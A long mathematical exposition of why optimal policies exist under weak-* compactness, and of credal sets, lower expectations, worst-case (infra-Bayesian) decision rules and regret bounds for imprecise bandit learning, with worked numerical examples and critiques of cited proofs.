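For example, let μ_n be the point mass at the record that lists the binary digits of n from last to first, followed by 0s. Along the even numbers, the first digit is always 0, but the second alternates. Along the multiples of 4, the second digit is also always 0, but the third alternates. Taking the kth multiple of 2ᵏ at stage k gives the diagonal sequence 2, 8, 24, 64, …, whose kth record begins with at least k 0s. The point masses along this sequence therefore converge to the point mass at the all-zero record.

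The compactness of prefix events also gives a direct proof, without the Riesz–Markov theorem, that a consistent table comes from a belief. If a prefix event is the union of countably many disjoint prefix events, finitely many of them already cover it, so the rest are empty. *Construction of local structure maps for cellular automata* (2013) uses this covering argument to show that finite additivity on such events implies countable additivity. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gets the same result from Cantor's intersection theorem, which states that a decreasing sequence of nonempty compact sets has a nonempty intersection. Carathéodory's theorem then extends the table to a measure.

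On other compact metric spaces we need the Riesz–Markov theorem. We run the diagonal argument on the expectations of a countable dense family of continuous functions, and the theorem then gives a belief whose expectations of those functions are the limits.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) notes that, as a consequence of compactness, there is a continuous map from the binary sequences onto the set of all beliefs about binary sequences. Any such belief can therefore be encoded as an infinite string of bits, and strings that agree for long enough encode beliefs that are close to each other.

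Δ(X) is not compact in total variation unless X is finite. Point masses at different records are at distance 1 from each other, so a sequence of point masses at distinct records has no convergent subsequence.

### Histories, environments and policies

Compactness of Δ(X) guarantees that some belief has the highest expected utility, namely the point mass at the best record. But an agent cannot choose the distribution of outcomes directly. It chooses a policy, and the distribution also depends on how the world responds.

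Suppose that at every step the agent takes one of finitely many actions and then receives one of finitely many observations. A history is a finite or infinite sequence of action–observation pairs. (*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses this word only for finite sequences and calls the infinite ones destinies.) A policy π gives a probability distribution over the next action for every finite history, and it is deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. An environment e gives a probability distribution over the next observation for every finite history and next action.

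The probability of a finite history is the product, over its steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation:

P(a₁o₁…a_To_T) = ∏ π(a_t | earlier steps) · e(o_t | earlier steps, a_t).

In the introduction's example, a bird chooses among three levers that release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. If it flips a coin to choose between the first two, the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probabilities of all finite histories form a consistent table, so in a fixed environment each policy π determines exactly one belief μ_π about infinite histories.

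A sequence of policies π_n converges to π if, for every finite history, the probability of each next action under π_n converges to its probability under π. If the policies are deterministic, then for every T, π_n agrees with π on all histories of fewer than T steps once n is large enough.

### The existence argument

To prove that a best policy exists, it is enough to check three things:

1. The set of policies is compact.
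2. The map from policies to beliefs about histories, π ↦ μ_π, is continuous.
3. The utility is a continuous function of the infinite history.

Let V be the supremum of expected utility over all policies, and choose policies π₁, π₂, … whose expected utilities approach V. The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence converges to a policy π. The beliefs μ_{π_n} converge to μ_π along this subsequence. Since the utility is continuous, the expected utilities of the policies in the subsequence converge to that of π. They also converge to V, so the expected utility of π is V.

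The policy set is compact by the same diagonal argument, since there are countably many finite histories and the distributions over finitely many actions form a compact set. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives another proof for deterministic policies. It defines the distance between two policies as e⁻ᵀ, where T is the first step at which they can differ. Up to any fixed step, policies can behave in only finitely many ways, so finitely many balls of any given radius cover the set. If the policies in a sequence eventually agree up to any fixed step, the sequence converges to a policy. Together, these two facts show that the set is compact.

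To check that the map from policies to beliefs is continuous, suppose two policies agree on all histories of fewer than T steps. They then give every history of length T the same probability, because the environment's factors in the product are the same for both. Let the distance between two infinite histories be γᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ, and let u be a utility whose values at any two histories differ by at most their distance. If we group the infinite histories by their first T steps, u varies by at most γᵀ within each group, and both policies give each group the same probability. Their expectations of u therefore differ by at most γᵀ. This bound holds for all such u, so the Wasserstein distance between the two beliefs is also at most γᵀ. Continuity follows because the Wasserstein metric gives the weak-* topology.

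This estimate holds for any environment, however erratically it responds to the history. Randomised policies may never agree exactly, but the probability of each finite history is a product of finitely many factors that all converge. These probabilities therefore converge too, and weak-* convergence follows by the prefix test.

For discounted losses, the *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* uses a longer argument that cuts off the total loss at a finite horizon N. It controls the error by applying the dominated convergence theorem to each policy separately, so N may depend on the policy, but the argument needs one N for a whole sequence of policies. This is easy to fix, because losses between 0 and 1 after time N add at most γᴺ⁺¹ to the normalised total under any policy.

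*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) has a similar bound for rewards. If two policies agree for the first k steps, their values in any environment differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after step k. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore loses almost no value and has only finitely many policies to search. The number is still unmanageable, since two actions and two observations already give 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies for ten steps. Working backwards from the horizon avoids listing every policy, but it still requires going through every history.

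### Why total variation does not work here

Suppose the agent can only act by pressing a button, and let π_n be the policy of pressing it only at step n. These policies converge to the policy of never pressing. In a deterministic environment, each policy produces a different history with certainty. For every n, the belief under π_n is therefore at total variation distance 1 from the belief under never pressing, so the map from policies to beliefs is not continuous in total variation.

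Total variation makes the condition on utilities easier to meet, since every bounded measurable utility has a continuous expectation. We could make the map from policies to beliefs continuous by calling two policies close only when their beliefs are close in total variation, but then the set of policies would no longer be compact. The choice of topology affects only the proof, not which policy, if any, is best.

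*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses total variation distance for distributions over a finite set of actions. This is harmless because total variation and the Wasserstein metric give the same topology on such distributions. The next post in the series recalls total variation just before it introduces a distance between sets of beliefs about infinite histories. A reader could easily conclude that total variation is the underlying metric, which would make the continuity result that follows false. But the formula the post recalls is a sum over outcomes, which suits finite sets, and the proof of the continuity result explicitly uses the weak topology. The result is correct with that topology, though the exposition is confusing.

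### A button with no best time to press

Now suppose the utility is 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if the button is first pressed at step n, and 0 if it is never pressed. As with Wyeth and Hutter's reward of 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, so no policy is best. Randomising doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. The set of policies is compact and the map from policies to beliefs is continuous, so the utility must be discontinuous. As n grows, the histories with a first press at step n converge to the history with no press, but their utilities tend to 1, while the utility of the history with no press is 0.

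Multiplying the payment by 0.9ⁿ restores a best policy:

| Step of the first press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Payment × 0.9ⁿ | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0 |

The discounted payments tend to 0, which is also the value of never pressing, so the utility is now continuous. The best policy is to press at the third step, but this depends on the discount factor as much as on the original goal. With a factor of 0.99 the best step is the sixth, and with 0.999 it is the ninth. As the factor approaches 1, the best policies converge to never pressing, which is the worst policy for the original goal.

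The same payoffs can also arise with a continuous utility. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's policy before the first step and immediately gives a reward of 1 if the agent would ever press the button, and that pressing at step n reduces utility by 2⁻ⁿ. Pressing at step n is then worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and never pressing is worth 0. The utility is continuous in the history because a late press reduces it by almost nothing. The map from policies to beliefs is discontinuous, because the agent is certain to get the reward at the start under every π_n but certain not to get it under their limit. The predictor is not an environment in the sense defined above, because it responds to the whole policy and not only to the actions taken so far. If it read only the first thousand steps of the policy, the map would be continuous and pressing at step 1000 would be best.

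Finally, a best policy may not exist because of which policies are available. If the agent has infinitely many actions at the first step, and the nth gives a reward of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, no action is best. Restricting the policies can have the same effect. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 2⁻ᵗ at every step t up to and including the press, and nothing after that. Never pressing is then best, with value 1. But if the agent is required to press eventually, the allowed policies exclude never pressing, which is the limit of pressing later and later, and none of them is best.

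### Whether existence matters

An agent without a best policy can still come as close as it likes to the supremum. For example, pressing the undiscounted button at step 10 gets within 0.001 of it. But common ways of choosing actions assume that a best policy exists. At every step n before a press, the supremum of what the agent can still achieve is 1 if it waits and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ if it presses, so an agent that always takes the action with the higher supremum waits forever and gets 0. To get anything, it has to settle on a nearly best plan and keep to it.

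An agent with a best plan at every step can still end up with nothing if its plans keep changing. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards of the current step and the next. It can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, and the offer keeps improving with each step. Its best plan is always to wait one step and then collect, so it never collects. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent avoids such changes of plan in every environment exactly when the proportions between its discount weights for future steps stay the same as it ages, as they do under geometric discounting.

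Their existence theorem is correct for discount weights with a finite sum, but they also state it for weights with an infinite sum, including no discounting at all, if the expected remaining reward tends to 0 under each policy. The undiscounted button is a counterexample. No reward remains after a press, and the policy of never pressing earns no reward at all, so the environment meets their condition but has no best policy. Their proof of continuity compares a fixed policy with others that agree with it for longer and longer, which requires the expected remaining reward to shrink at a common rate for all policies. Weights with a finite sum ensure such a rate.

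### Randomised policies and unknown environments

When an agent maximises expected utility in one environment, some best policy is deterministic. The agent could draw an action for every finite history in advance and then follow the resulting deterministic policy, which gives the same belief about histories as randomising along the way. The value of a randomised policy is therefore an average of the values of deterministic policies, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This largest value exists because the deterministic policies also form a compact set.

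The *proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* writes this average as a sum over countably many deterministic policies, which is not general enough. If an agent chooses its action by flipping a fair coin at every step, each deterministic policy has probability 0, so the average has to be an integral with respect to a probability measure on the set of deterministic policies.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use such measures for learners with partial feedback, and rely on the weak-* compactness of a set of probability measures to prove that a best policy exists. Their learner has finitely many actions and a fixed number of rounds, but the set of possible signals is arbitrary, so the space of deterministic policies need not be metrisable. It is still compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which states that any product of compact spaces is compact. The regular probability measures on it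 are then weak-* compact. Regret, the learner's loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight, is a continuous function of the deterministic policy. Expected regret is therefore weak-*-continuous in the measure, and some measure minimises it.

The existence argument also covers an agent that doesn't know its environment. An agent with a prior over environments can average their predictions, weighting each environment by its probability given the history so far. This average is itself an environment, so a best policy for it exists. Wyeth and Hutter use the same argument for AIXI with a continuous utility. Their histories can end, so the space must include finite histories, and it remains compact if each of these is an isolated point. They instead name the topology generated by the sets of all extensions of a given string, in which only constant functions are continuous. But the condition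 they write out for utilities is correct, and their conclusion holds.

A best policy under a prior may still turn out badly. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes a pair of environments in which the first action sends the agent to heaven or hell forever. Going left leads to heaven in the first environment and hell in the second, and going right does the opposite. If the agent gives the first environment probability 0.4 and the second 0.6, its best policy is to go right, which sends it to hell with probability 0.4. No policy does well in both environments, and the agent learns which one it is in only when it is too late to change the outcome.

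## Describing a set of beliefs by its worst-case expectations

In the example of heaven and hell, the best policy depends on the prior probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. An agent with no good reason to choose a particular prior can instead keep a set of beliefs and judge each option by its smallest expected utility over the set. The resulting functional is no longer linear, but it determines the set of beliefs, just as a linear functional determines a single belief.

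A credal set K is a nonempty, weak-*-closed, convex set of probability measures on X. Its lower expectation is

Λ(f) = min E_μ[f], over all μ in K.

Some belief in K attains the minimum because K is a closed subset of the compact space Δ(X) and the expectation of f is a continuous function of the belief. Which belief attains it usually depends on f. If K contains a single belief, Λ is the ordinary expectation under that belief. If K is all of Δ(X), Λ sends each function to its minimum over X.

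### A coin with an uncertain bias

Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A bet f that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails has a lower expectation of 0.25. The lower expectation of −f is −0.75, because someone who has to pay out on heads does worst when heads is most likely. A linear functional would give f and −f values that add up to 0, but these two add up to −0.5.

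The upper expectation of f, its largest expectation over K, is −Λ(−f), which is 0.75 here. An agent that goes by lower expectations will pay at most 0.25 for the bet and sell it for at least 0.75. In *Imprecise Probability I*, these are the buying and selling prices of the event, and the gap between them helps distinguish the agent's ignorance about the coin from randomness in the coin itself. The gap is zero for a coin known to be fair, even though its flips are maximally unpredictable.

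*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) motivates credal sets with Ellsberg's paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Subjects usually value a $100 bet on either colour more highly if the ball comes from the first urn. But under any single belief about the second urn, the expected payoffs of its two bets add to $100, so they can't both be below the $50 expected from a bet on the first. If the credal set instead includes every chance of red from 0.25 to 0.75, the lower expectation of each bet on the second urn is $25.

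### The duality theorem

Every lower expectation has four properties:

- it is monotone: if f ≤ g, then Λ(f) ≤ Λ(g);
- it is superadditive: Λ(f + g) ≥ Λ(f) + Λ(g);
- it is positively homogeneous: Λ(cf) = cΛ(f) for every number c ≥ 0;
- it adds constants: Λ(f + c) = Λ(f) + c for every number c.

Superadditivity holds because the worst belief for f + g, which need not be the worst for f or for g, gives f and g expectations of at least Λ(f) and Λ(g), respectively. The other properties hold for each expectation, and taking the minimum preserves them.

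Conversely, any functional Λ on C(X) with these four properties is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set, namely

K = {μ in Δ(X) : E_μ[g] ≥ Λ(g) for every g in C(X)}.

This set is closed because each inequality involves the expectation of one continuous function, and convex because the expectation under a mixture of beliefs is the same mixture of their expectations. We have to show that for every f, some belief in K gives f an expectation of exactly Λ(f).

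The properties imply that Λ(c) = c for every constant c, so Λ(g) lies between the minimum and maximum of g. They also imply that |Λ(f) − Λ(g)| ≤ ‖f − g‖, since f ≤ g + ‖f − g‖. So Λ is continuous in the sup norm, although we didn't assume this.

Now fix f, and let Φ(cf) = cΛ(f) for every real number c. This defines a linear functional on the multiples of f, and Φ ≥ Λ on all of them. For c ≥ 0 the two are equal. For c < 0, superadditivity gives 0 = Λ(f − f) ≥ Λ(f) + Λ(−f), so Λ(−f) ≤ −Λ(f), and multiplying both sides by |c| gives Λ(cf) ≤ cΛ(f) = Φ(cf).

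The Hahn–Banach theorem states that Φ extends to a linear functional on all of C(X) that is still nowhere below Λ. The proof adds one function at a time. Suppose we have defined Φ on a linear subspace V, and h is a function outside V. We need a value v for Φ(h). By positive homogeneity, it is enough that

Λ(g + h) − Φ(g) ≤ v ≤ Φ(g′) − Λ(g′ − h) for all g and g′ in V.

Such a v exists if no lower bound exceeds any upper bound, and this follows from superadditivity:

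Λ(g + h) + Λ(g′ − h) ≤ Λ(g + g′) ≤ Φ(g + g′) = Φ(g) + Φ(g′).

The bounds often leave a range of values for v. In the coin example, if V consists of the constants and h is the bet on heads, v can be any number from 0.25 to 0.75. Each choice gives one of the coins in K.

C(X) has a countable dense family, so we can add its members one by one and then extend Φ to the remaining functions by continuity. Φ is continuous because Φ(g) ≥ Λ(g) ≥ min g, and applying this to both g and −g gives |Φ(g)| ≤ ‖g‖.

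The extended functional Φ is positive, since g ≥ 0 implies Φ(g) ≥ Λ(g) ≥ 0. We have Φ(1) ≥ Λ(1) = 1 and Φ(−1) ≥ Λ(−1) = −1, so Φ(1) = 1. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, Φ is the expectation under some belief μ. This belief is in K because Φ ≥ Λ everywhere, and its expectation of f is Λ(f).

It remains to show that no other credal set has the same lower expectation. Suppose K′ does. Every belief in K′ satisfies the inequalities that define K, so K′ is contained in K. If some ν in K were not in K′, another form of the Hahn–Banach theorem, which separates a point from a compact convex set, would give a weak-*-continuous linear functional whose value at ν is strictly below its minimum over K′. As we saw when choosing utilities, such a functional is the integral of some continuous function f. But then E_ν[f] < Λ(f), which contradicts ν being in K.

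For finite spaces, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) states the same formula for recovering K and notes that linear programming computes Λ(f) efficiently.

### Where closedness, convexity and compactness enter

Uniqueness requires K to be closed and convex. The two coins with biases 0.25 and 0.75, taken alone, have the same worst-case expectations as the whole interval between them. So do all the coins with biases strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, if we replace the minimum with an infimum. No choice by worst-case expectation can reveal which of these sets an agent has in mind. Kosoy therefore considers only closed convex sets. (She writes the worst case as a minimum even for an arbitrary set, which again has to be an infimum if the set isn't closed.)

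The existence part uses compactness of X to turn Φ into a countably additive measure. On the real line, which is not compact, the functional that sends each bounded continuous function to its lower limit as x → ∞ has all four properties, but no probability measure satisfies the inequalities that define K. Such a measure would have to give probability 1 to every interval [k, ∞), which countable additivity rules out because these intervals have no point in common.

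The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that models of this type have a long history. Kosoy and Pathak trace the term "credal set" to Isaac Levi and the general theory of imprecise probability to Peter Walley, who called lower expectations "lower previsions". In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule of maximising the lower expectation from axioms about preferences. They restricted the independence axiom to mixtures with constant payoffs and added a preference for hedging, which corresponds to superadditivity. Shige Peng's sublinear expectations, from probability theory and mathematical finance, are upper expectations with the corresponding properties. The geometric side describes a convex set by the extreme values of linear functionals on it. Caprio and colleagues trace this to work by Rådström and Hörmander in the 1950s.

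Walley's theory doesn't require countable additivity, but on a compact space, as we saw, this makes no difference to the expectations of continuous functions.

### Checking a table of lower expectations

We earlier turned a consistent table of prefix probabilities into a belief. Caprio and colleagues prove a similar theorem for credal sets. Let u₁, u₂, … be a dense sequence in C(X), and suppose a table proposes a lower expectation ℓ_n for each u_n. (They use upper expectations, which only changes signs.) The table comes from a credal set exactly when, for every finite choice of functions from the sequence, relabelled u₀, …, u_m here, and all nonnegative numbers s₀, …, s_m,

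max over x of [ Σ s_i(u_i(x) − ℓ_i) − s₀(u₀(x) − ℓ₀) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs from i = 1 to m. The credal set is then unique and contains the beliefs that give every u_n an expectation of at least ℓ_n.

This is Walley's coherence condition, which is easiest to understand in terms of prices. Suppose an agent would pay at most 0.25 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, and at most 1.1 for a bet that pays 2 on heads and 1 on tails. The larger bet is the smaller one plus a certain payment of 1, so the agent should be willing to pay at least 1.25 for it. With u₀ as the larger bet, u₁ as the smaller one, and s₀ = s₁ = 1, the expression in brackets is −0.15 on both heads and tails, so the table fails the condition. When s₀ = 0, the condition excludes any collection of purchases that is certain to lose money.

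As with prefix probabilities, finitely many entries can expose any faulty table but can't confirm an infinite one.

Caprio and colleagues also extend weak-* convergence to credal sets. They use the Hausdorff distance, which is at most ε when every belief in either set lies within ε of some belief in the other under the metric ρ from the discussion of convergence. Their results imply that credal sets K_n converge to K exactly when Λ_n(f) → Λ(f) for every continuous f. With this distance, the set of all credal sets on X is compact.

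### Why the probabilities of events are not enough

The probabilities of events determine a single belief, but their lower probabilities do not determine a credal set, even on a space with three points.

Write a belief about three outcomes as a list of their probabilities. Let K₆ be the convex hull (the set of all mixtures) of the six orderings of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Let K₃ be the convex hull of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). In both sets, the probability of each outcome ranges from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability of any pair of outcomes is 1 minus the probability of the third, so its minimum is 0.5 in both sets. But the sets give different values to a payoff of 2, 1 or 0 for the respective outcomes:

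| Lower expectation of | K₆ | K₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Any one outcome | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Any two outcomes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payoff (2, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The minimum over K₆ occurs at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), where the expected payoff is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The three beliefs that generate K₃ have expected payoffs 1.3, 0.9 and 0.8.

The payoff is the sum of a bet of 1 on the first outcome and a bet of 1 on either of the first two. The lower probabilities of these events are 0.2 and 0.5, so superadditivity gives a lower expectation of at least 0.7. The lower expectations differ because the belief (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in K₆ minimises both probabilities at once, while no belief in K₃ does. In K₃, the first event is least likely under (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the second under (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

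K₆ contains every belief that gives each event at least its lower probability. An agent that started with K₃ but stored only those lower probabilities would therefore have to use K₆, and would undervalue the payoff by 0.1.

Bounds on the probabilities of a few events are enough to describe certain credal sets. Caprio and colleagues consider a finite set of labels, each with a plausibility between 0 and 1, where at least one label has plausibility 1. Their credal set contains the beliefs that give each event a probability no higher than the plausibility of its most plausible label. With plausibilities 1, 0.5 and 0.2, the set consists of all beliefs that give the first label a probability of at least 0.5 and the first two together at least 0.8. Credal sets of this kind arise in conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives nested sets of plausible labels.

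### Repeated flips of the uncertain coin

The range from 0.25 to 0.75 doesn't by itself determine a credal set for an infinite sequence of flips, with heads recorded as 1. If the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, we can take the closed convex hull of the beliefs that describe independent flips with a bias in this range. If the bias may change from flip to flip, perhaps in response to earlier results, the credal set should contain every belief μ with

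0.25·μ(w) ≤ μ(w1) ≤ 0.75·μ(w) for every finite string w.

Each inequality is linear in μ and involves only the probabilities of prefix events, so this set is also weak-*-closed and convex.

The discounted reward has lower expectation 0.25 under both assumptions, because its worst case is a bias of 0.25 at every flip. The assumptions give different lower expectations for a payoff that is 1 if the first two flips differ and 0 otherwise. With a fixed bias p, the expectation is 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.375. If the bias can depend on the first flip, the second flip can have a 0.25 chance of differing from the first, whatever the first was, so the lower expectation is 0.25.

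A range for the first flip and a range for each later flip can't express the assumption that the bias stays the same. Škulj makes a similar point about Markov chains. He describes two successive states by a credal set of joint distributions, which can express strictly more than a set of initial distributions combined with a set of transition probabilities.

### Choosing a policy by its worst case

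Now suppose an agent has a set of possible environments instead of a single one. Every policy π leads to a belief about infinite histories in each environment, and the closed convex hull of these beliefs is a credal set K_π. For a continuous utility u, the worst-case value of the policy is

V(π) = min E_μ[u], over all μ in K_π.

Some belief in K_π attains this minimum. If the set of environments isn't closed, that belief may not come from any environment in the set, but only be a limit of beliefs that come from such environments.

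A policy with the highest worst-case value also exists. As with a single environment, two deterministic policies that agree on all histories of fewer than T steps have expected utilities that differ by at most τ_T(u), where τ_T(u) is again the most that events after time T can change u. This bound does not depend on the environment, so the policies' worst-case values also differ by at most τ_T(u). Since τ_T(u) → 0, V is continuous on the compact set of deterministic policies and therefore attains a maximum. The argument works for any set of environments, which need not be closed or even countable.

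The result also covers an agent with several hypotheses, each a set of environments, and a prior over them. If the hypotheses have prior weights p₁, p₂, … and worst-case values V₁, V₂, …, the sum p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … is again continuous and has a maximum. If the agent uses losses instead of utilities, it minimises the largest expected loss, so this rule is often called minimax.

Randomising can now help. If heaven is worth 1 and hell 0, going left and going right both have a worst case of 0. Flipping a fair coin to choose the direction gives heaven with probability ½ in both environments, so the worst-case expectation is ½. Kosoy contrasts this with Bayesian decisions, where randomising never helps. The advantage disappears if the environment can predict or influence the coin flip.

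Mathematically, the agent plays a zero-sum game against an opponent who chooses a belief from the credal set. In the example, the opponent's best choice is to give both environments probability ½, which leaves the agent with an expected utility of ½ whatever it does. Kosoy stresses that this opponent only represents aversion to uncertainty that the agent can't quantify.

### Credal sets as hypotheses for learning

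A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", whose rewards the learner discovers by trying them. In the standard stochastic version, each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards. Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. After the learner chooses an arm, nature may use any distribution in that arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and the learner knows only a class of hypotheses that contains the true one.

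In one of her examples, the learner sets the traffic lights on roads to a beach and a cinema. The hypothesis fixes the expected traffic on a third road, which crosses the other two, and the expected total number of leisure trips, but not how those trips divide between the beach and the cinema. Each condition fixes the expectation of a continuous function, so the beliefs that satisfy both form a credal set. If both lights have a one-minute cycle and are red for 30 seconds on the beach road and 40 seconds on the cinema road, the average waits are 7.5 and 13.3 seconds. In the worst case, all the leisure drivers go to the cinema. Shortening the red light on the cinema road would reduce their wait but delay drivers on the third road.

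Learning theory measures performance by regret, the difference between a benchmark and the reward the learner actually collects. Appel and Kosoy define it for a general class of repeated decisions. If M is the true hypothesis, let V_M be the best worst-case expected reward that any single action guarantees under M. The regret over T rounds is

T·V_M − (expected total reward),

for whichever environment consistent with M makes this largest. Comparing the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, as is usual in adversarial reinforcement learning, would be too demanding. In some problems of this kind, regret against that benchmark grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

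More than one hypothesis can be true at once. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 on heads, one hypothesis is that the chance of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75, and another is that it is between 0.6 and 0.75. If the chance is always 0.7, both hypotheses are true. A learner with low regret under every hypothesis must then get an average reward of nearly 0.6 or more per round.

This also affects how a learner should compare hypotheses. Data from a fair coin can't refute either the hypothesis that the coin is fair or the hypothesis that its bias lies between 0.25 and 0.75, but data from a coin with bias 0.75 can refute only the first. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from one credal set to another as the largest distance from any belief in the first set to the nearest belief in the second. This distance is asymmetric, and it is 0 whenever the second set contains the first.

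They use this distance to bound regret in terms of how much information the learner's actions provide about the hypotheses. For reinforcement learning with T episodes of H steps, S states and A actions, their bound is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which grows faster with the number of episodes. Their learner isn't computationally efficient. It forms its estimates by imitating a prediction market, which the announcement *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory* connects to Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical statements.

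Kosoy and Pathak found a case where a learner can run in polynomial time. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear. A hypothesis is a system of linear equations relating the arm to the mean outcome, and the credal set for an arm contains every distribution whose mean satisfies the equations. Their learner has regret of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can achieve a smaller power of T.

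A simpler version of their algorithm shows the role of the worst case. The learner keeps a set, small at first, of mean outcomes it considers possible, and chooses the arm with the best worst case over this set. It plays that arm for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the set, the learner enlarges the set. This happens only about log T times. Otherwise, the average reward is at least the worst case the learner calculated, which is close to the benchmark or better. The learner is thus optimistic in keeping the set small, but it plans for the worst outcome in that set. This version has regret of order T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved the bound to √T.

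Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, finding the arm with the best worst case is NP-hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. An agent may therefore be unable to use credal sets in practice even when they have good regret bounds.

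### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics of worst-case evaluation argue that it gives too much weight to disasters that are merely possible. A person might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but few people would choose a plan by how well it turns out in that case.

Defenders of infra-Bayesianism reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open. A hypothesis can include an upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is reliable. The agent also has a prior over hypotheses, so one pessimistic hypothesis need not determine its choices. For example, suppose it gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 0.1 to the hypothesis that any bias is possible. It then values a bet that pays 1 on heads at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, whereas the second hypothesis alone would give 0. A hypothesis on which the agent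 is doomed whatever it does gives every policy the same value, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

This reply is less convincing when the worst outcomes of the options differ. Suppose going out is worth 1 on an ordinary day but could lead to an outcome worth −1000, while staying at home is always worth 0. If the agent gives weight ε to the hypothesis that anything can happen, going out is worth (1 − ε) − 1000ε, and the agent stays at home whenever ε exceeds 1/1001. A Bayesian who gave the same weight to a hypothesis on which disaster is certain would also stay at home, but could instead spread that weight over better and worse outcomes, which the worst-case rule doesn't allow. The agent's caution therefore depends on how much its hypotheses rule out and how much weight it gives the vague ones.

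One alternative is the Hurwicz rule, which gives weight t to the worst case and 1 − t to the best. Its defenders and critics have less to disagree about than it seems, because any single choice by this rule is also a worst-case choice for a smaller credal set. Let a be the option the Hurwicz rule selects, let ν be the belief in K most favourable to a, and let

K_t = {tμ + (1 − t)ν : μ in K}.

The worst-case value of a over K_t equals its Hurwicz value over K. For any other option, the worst-case value over K_t is at most its Hurwicz value over K, because ν need not be the most favourable belief for that option. So a also has the best worst-case value over K_t. But K_t depends on the options and the utility function, so it may not describe a belief the agent could hold before it knows what it has to decide.

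A method can also keep both extremes without combining them. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train image classifiers on labels such as "at least 70% probability of cat", which describe credal sets. One part of the classifier minimises the worst-case loss over these sets and another minimises the best-case loss. The difference between their predictions is a measure of uncertainty, and the average provides a single forecast when the user needs one. Suppose a classifier gives a cat probability 0.6 and two other classes 0.3 and 0.1. Its logarithmic loss under the 70% label ranges from 0.51, if the image is certain to show a cat, to 1.05, if the remaining 30% all goes to the class with predicted probability 0.1.

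A cautious agent can also miss a certain gain if it considers offers one at a time. With the uncertain coin, it would refuse to pay 0.4 for a bet that pays 1 on heads, since the bet's lower expectation is 0.25, and it would refuse the same offer on tails. It would accept the two bets as a package, which costs 0.8 and pays 1 for certain, because the lower expectation of a constant is the constant itself. The bets it accepts separately can't add up to a certain loss, though. If each has a nonnegative lower expectation after subtracting its price, then by superadditivity so does their sum. To avoid missing certain gains, the agent has to evaluate whole policies, including how it would respond to later offers.

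## Updating worst-case expectations with concave functionals

An agent that fixes a complete policy at the start never has to update its credal set, because the policy already contains a response to every observation. Most agents instead work out their next choice after each observation. An agent with a single belief can condition on what it has seen and will still want to follow its original plan, but an agent with a credal set may abandon its plan if it conditions each belief separately. Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that avoids this, though the resulting functional need not be the lower expectation of any credal set.

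### An update that preserves the plan

Suppose there are three outcomes, x, y and z, and the event L consists of x and y. The credal set contains two beliefs, p and q, and all their mixtures:

| Belief | x | y | z | Probability of L | Probability of x given L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| q | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The agent receives 1 if the outcome is z. If L occurs, it must choose between a bet that pays 1 on x and nothing on y, and a sure payment of 0.3. Before the agent observes anything, the bet has expected value 0.8 under p and 0.6 under q, so its worst case is 0.6. The sure payment has expected value 0.44 under p and 0.72 under q, so its worst case is 0.44. The agent plans to take the bet because its worst case is higher.

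Now L occurs. If the agent conditions p and q separately, the bet is worth 0.75 under one and 0 under the other. Its worst case is 0, so the agent switches to the sure payment. Separate conditioning discards two facts that mattered to the plan: q gave L only half the probability that p did, and under q the agent had a good chance of receiving 1 from z.

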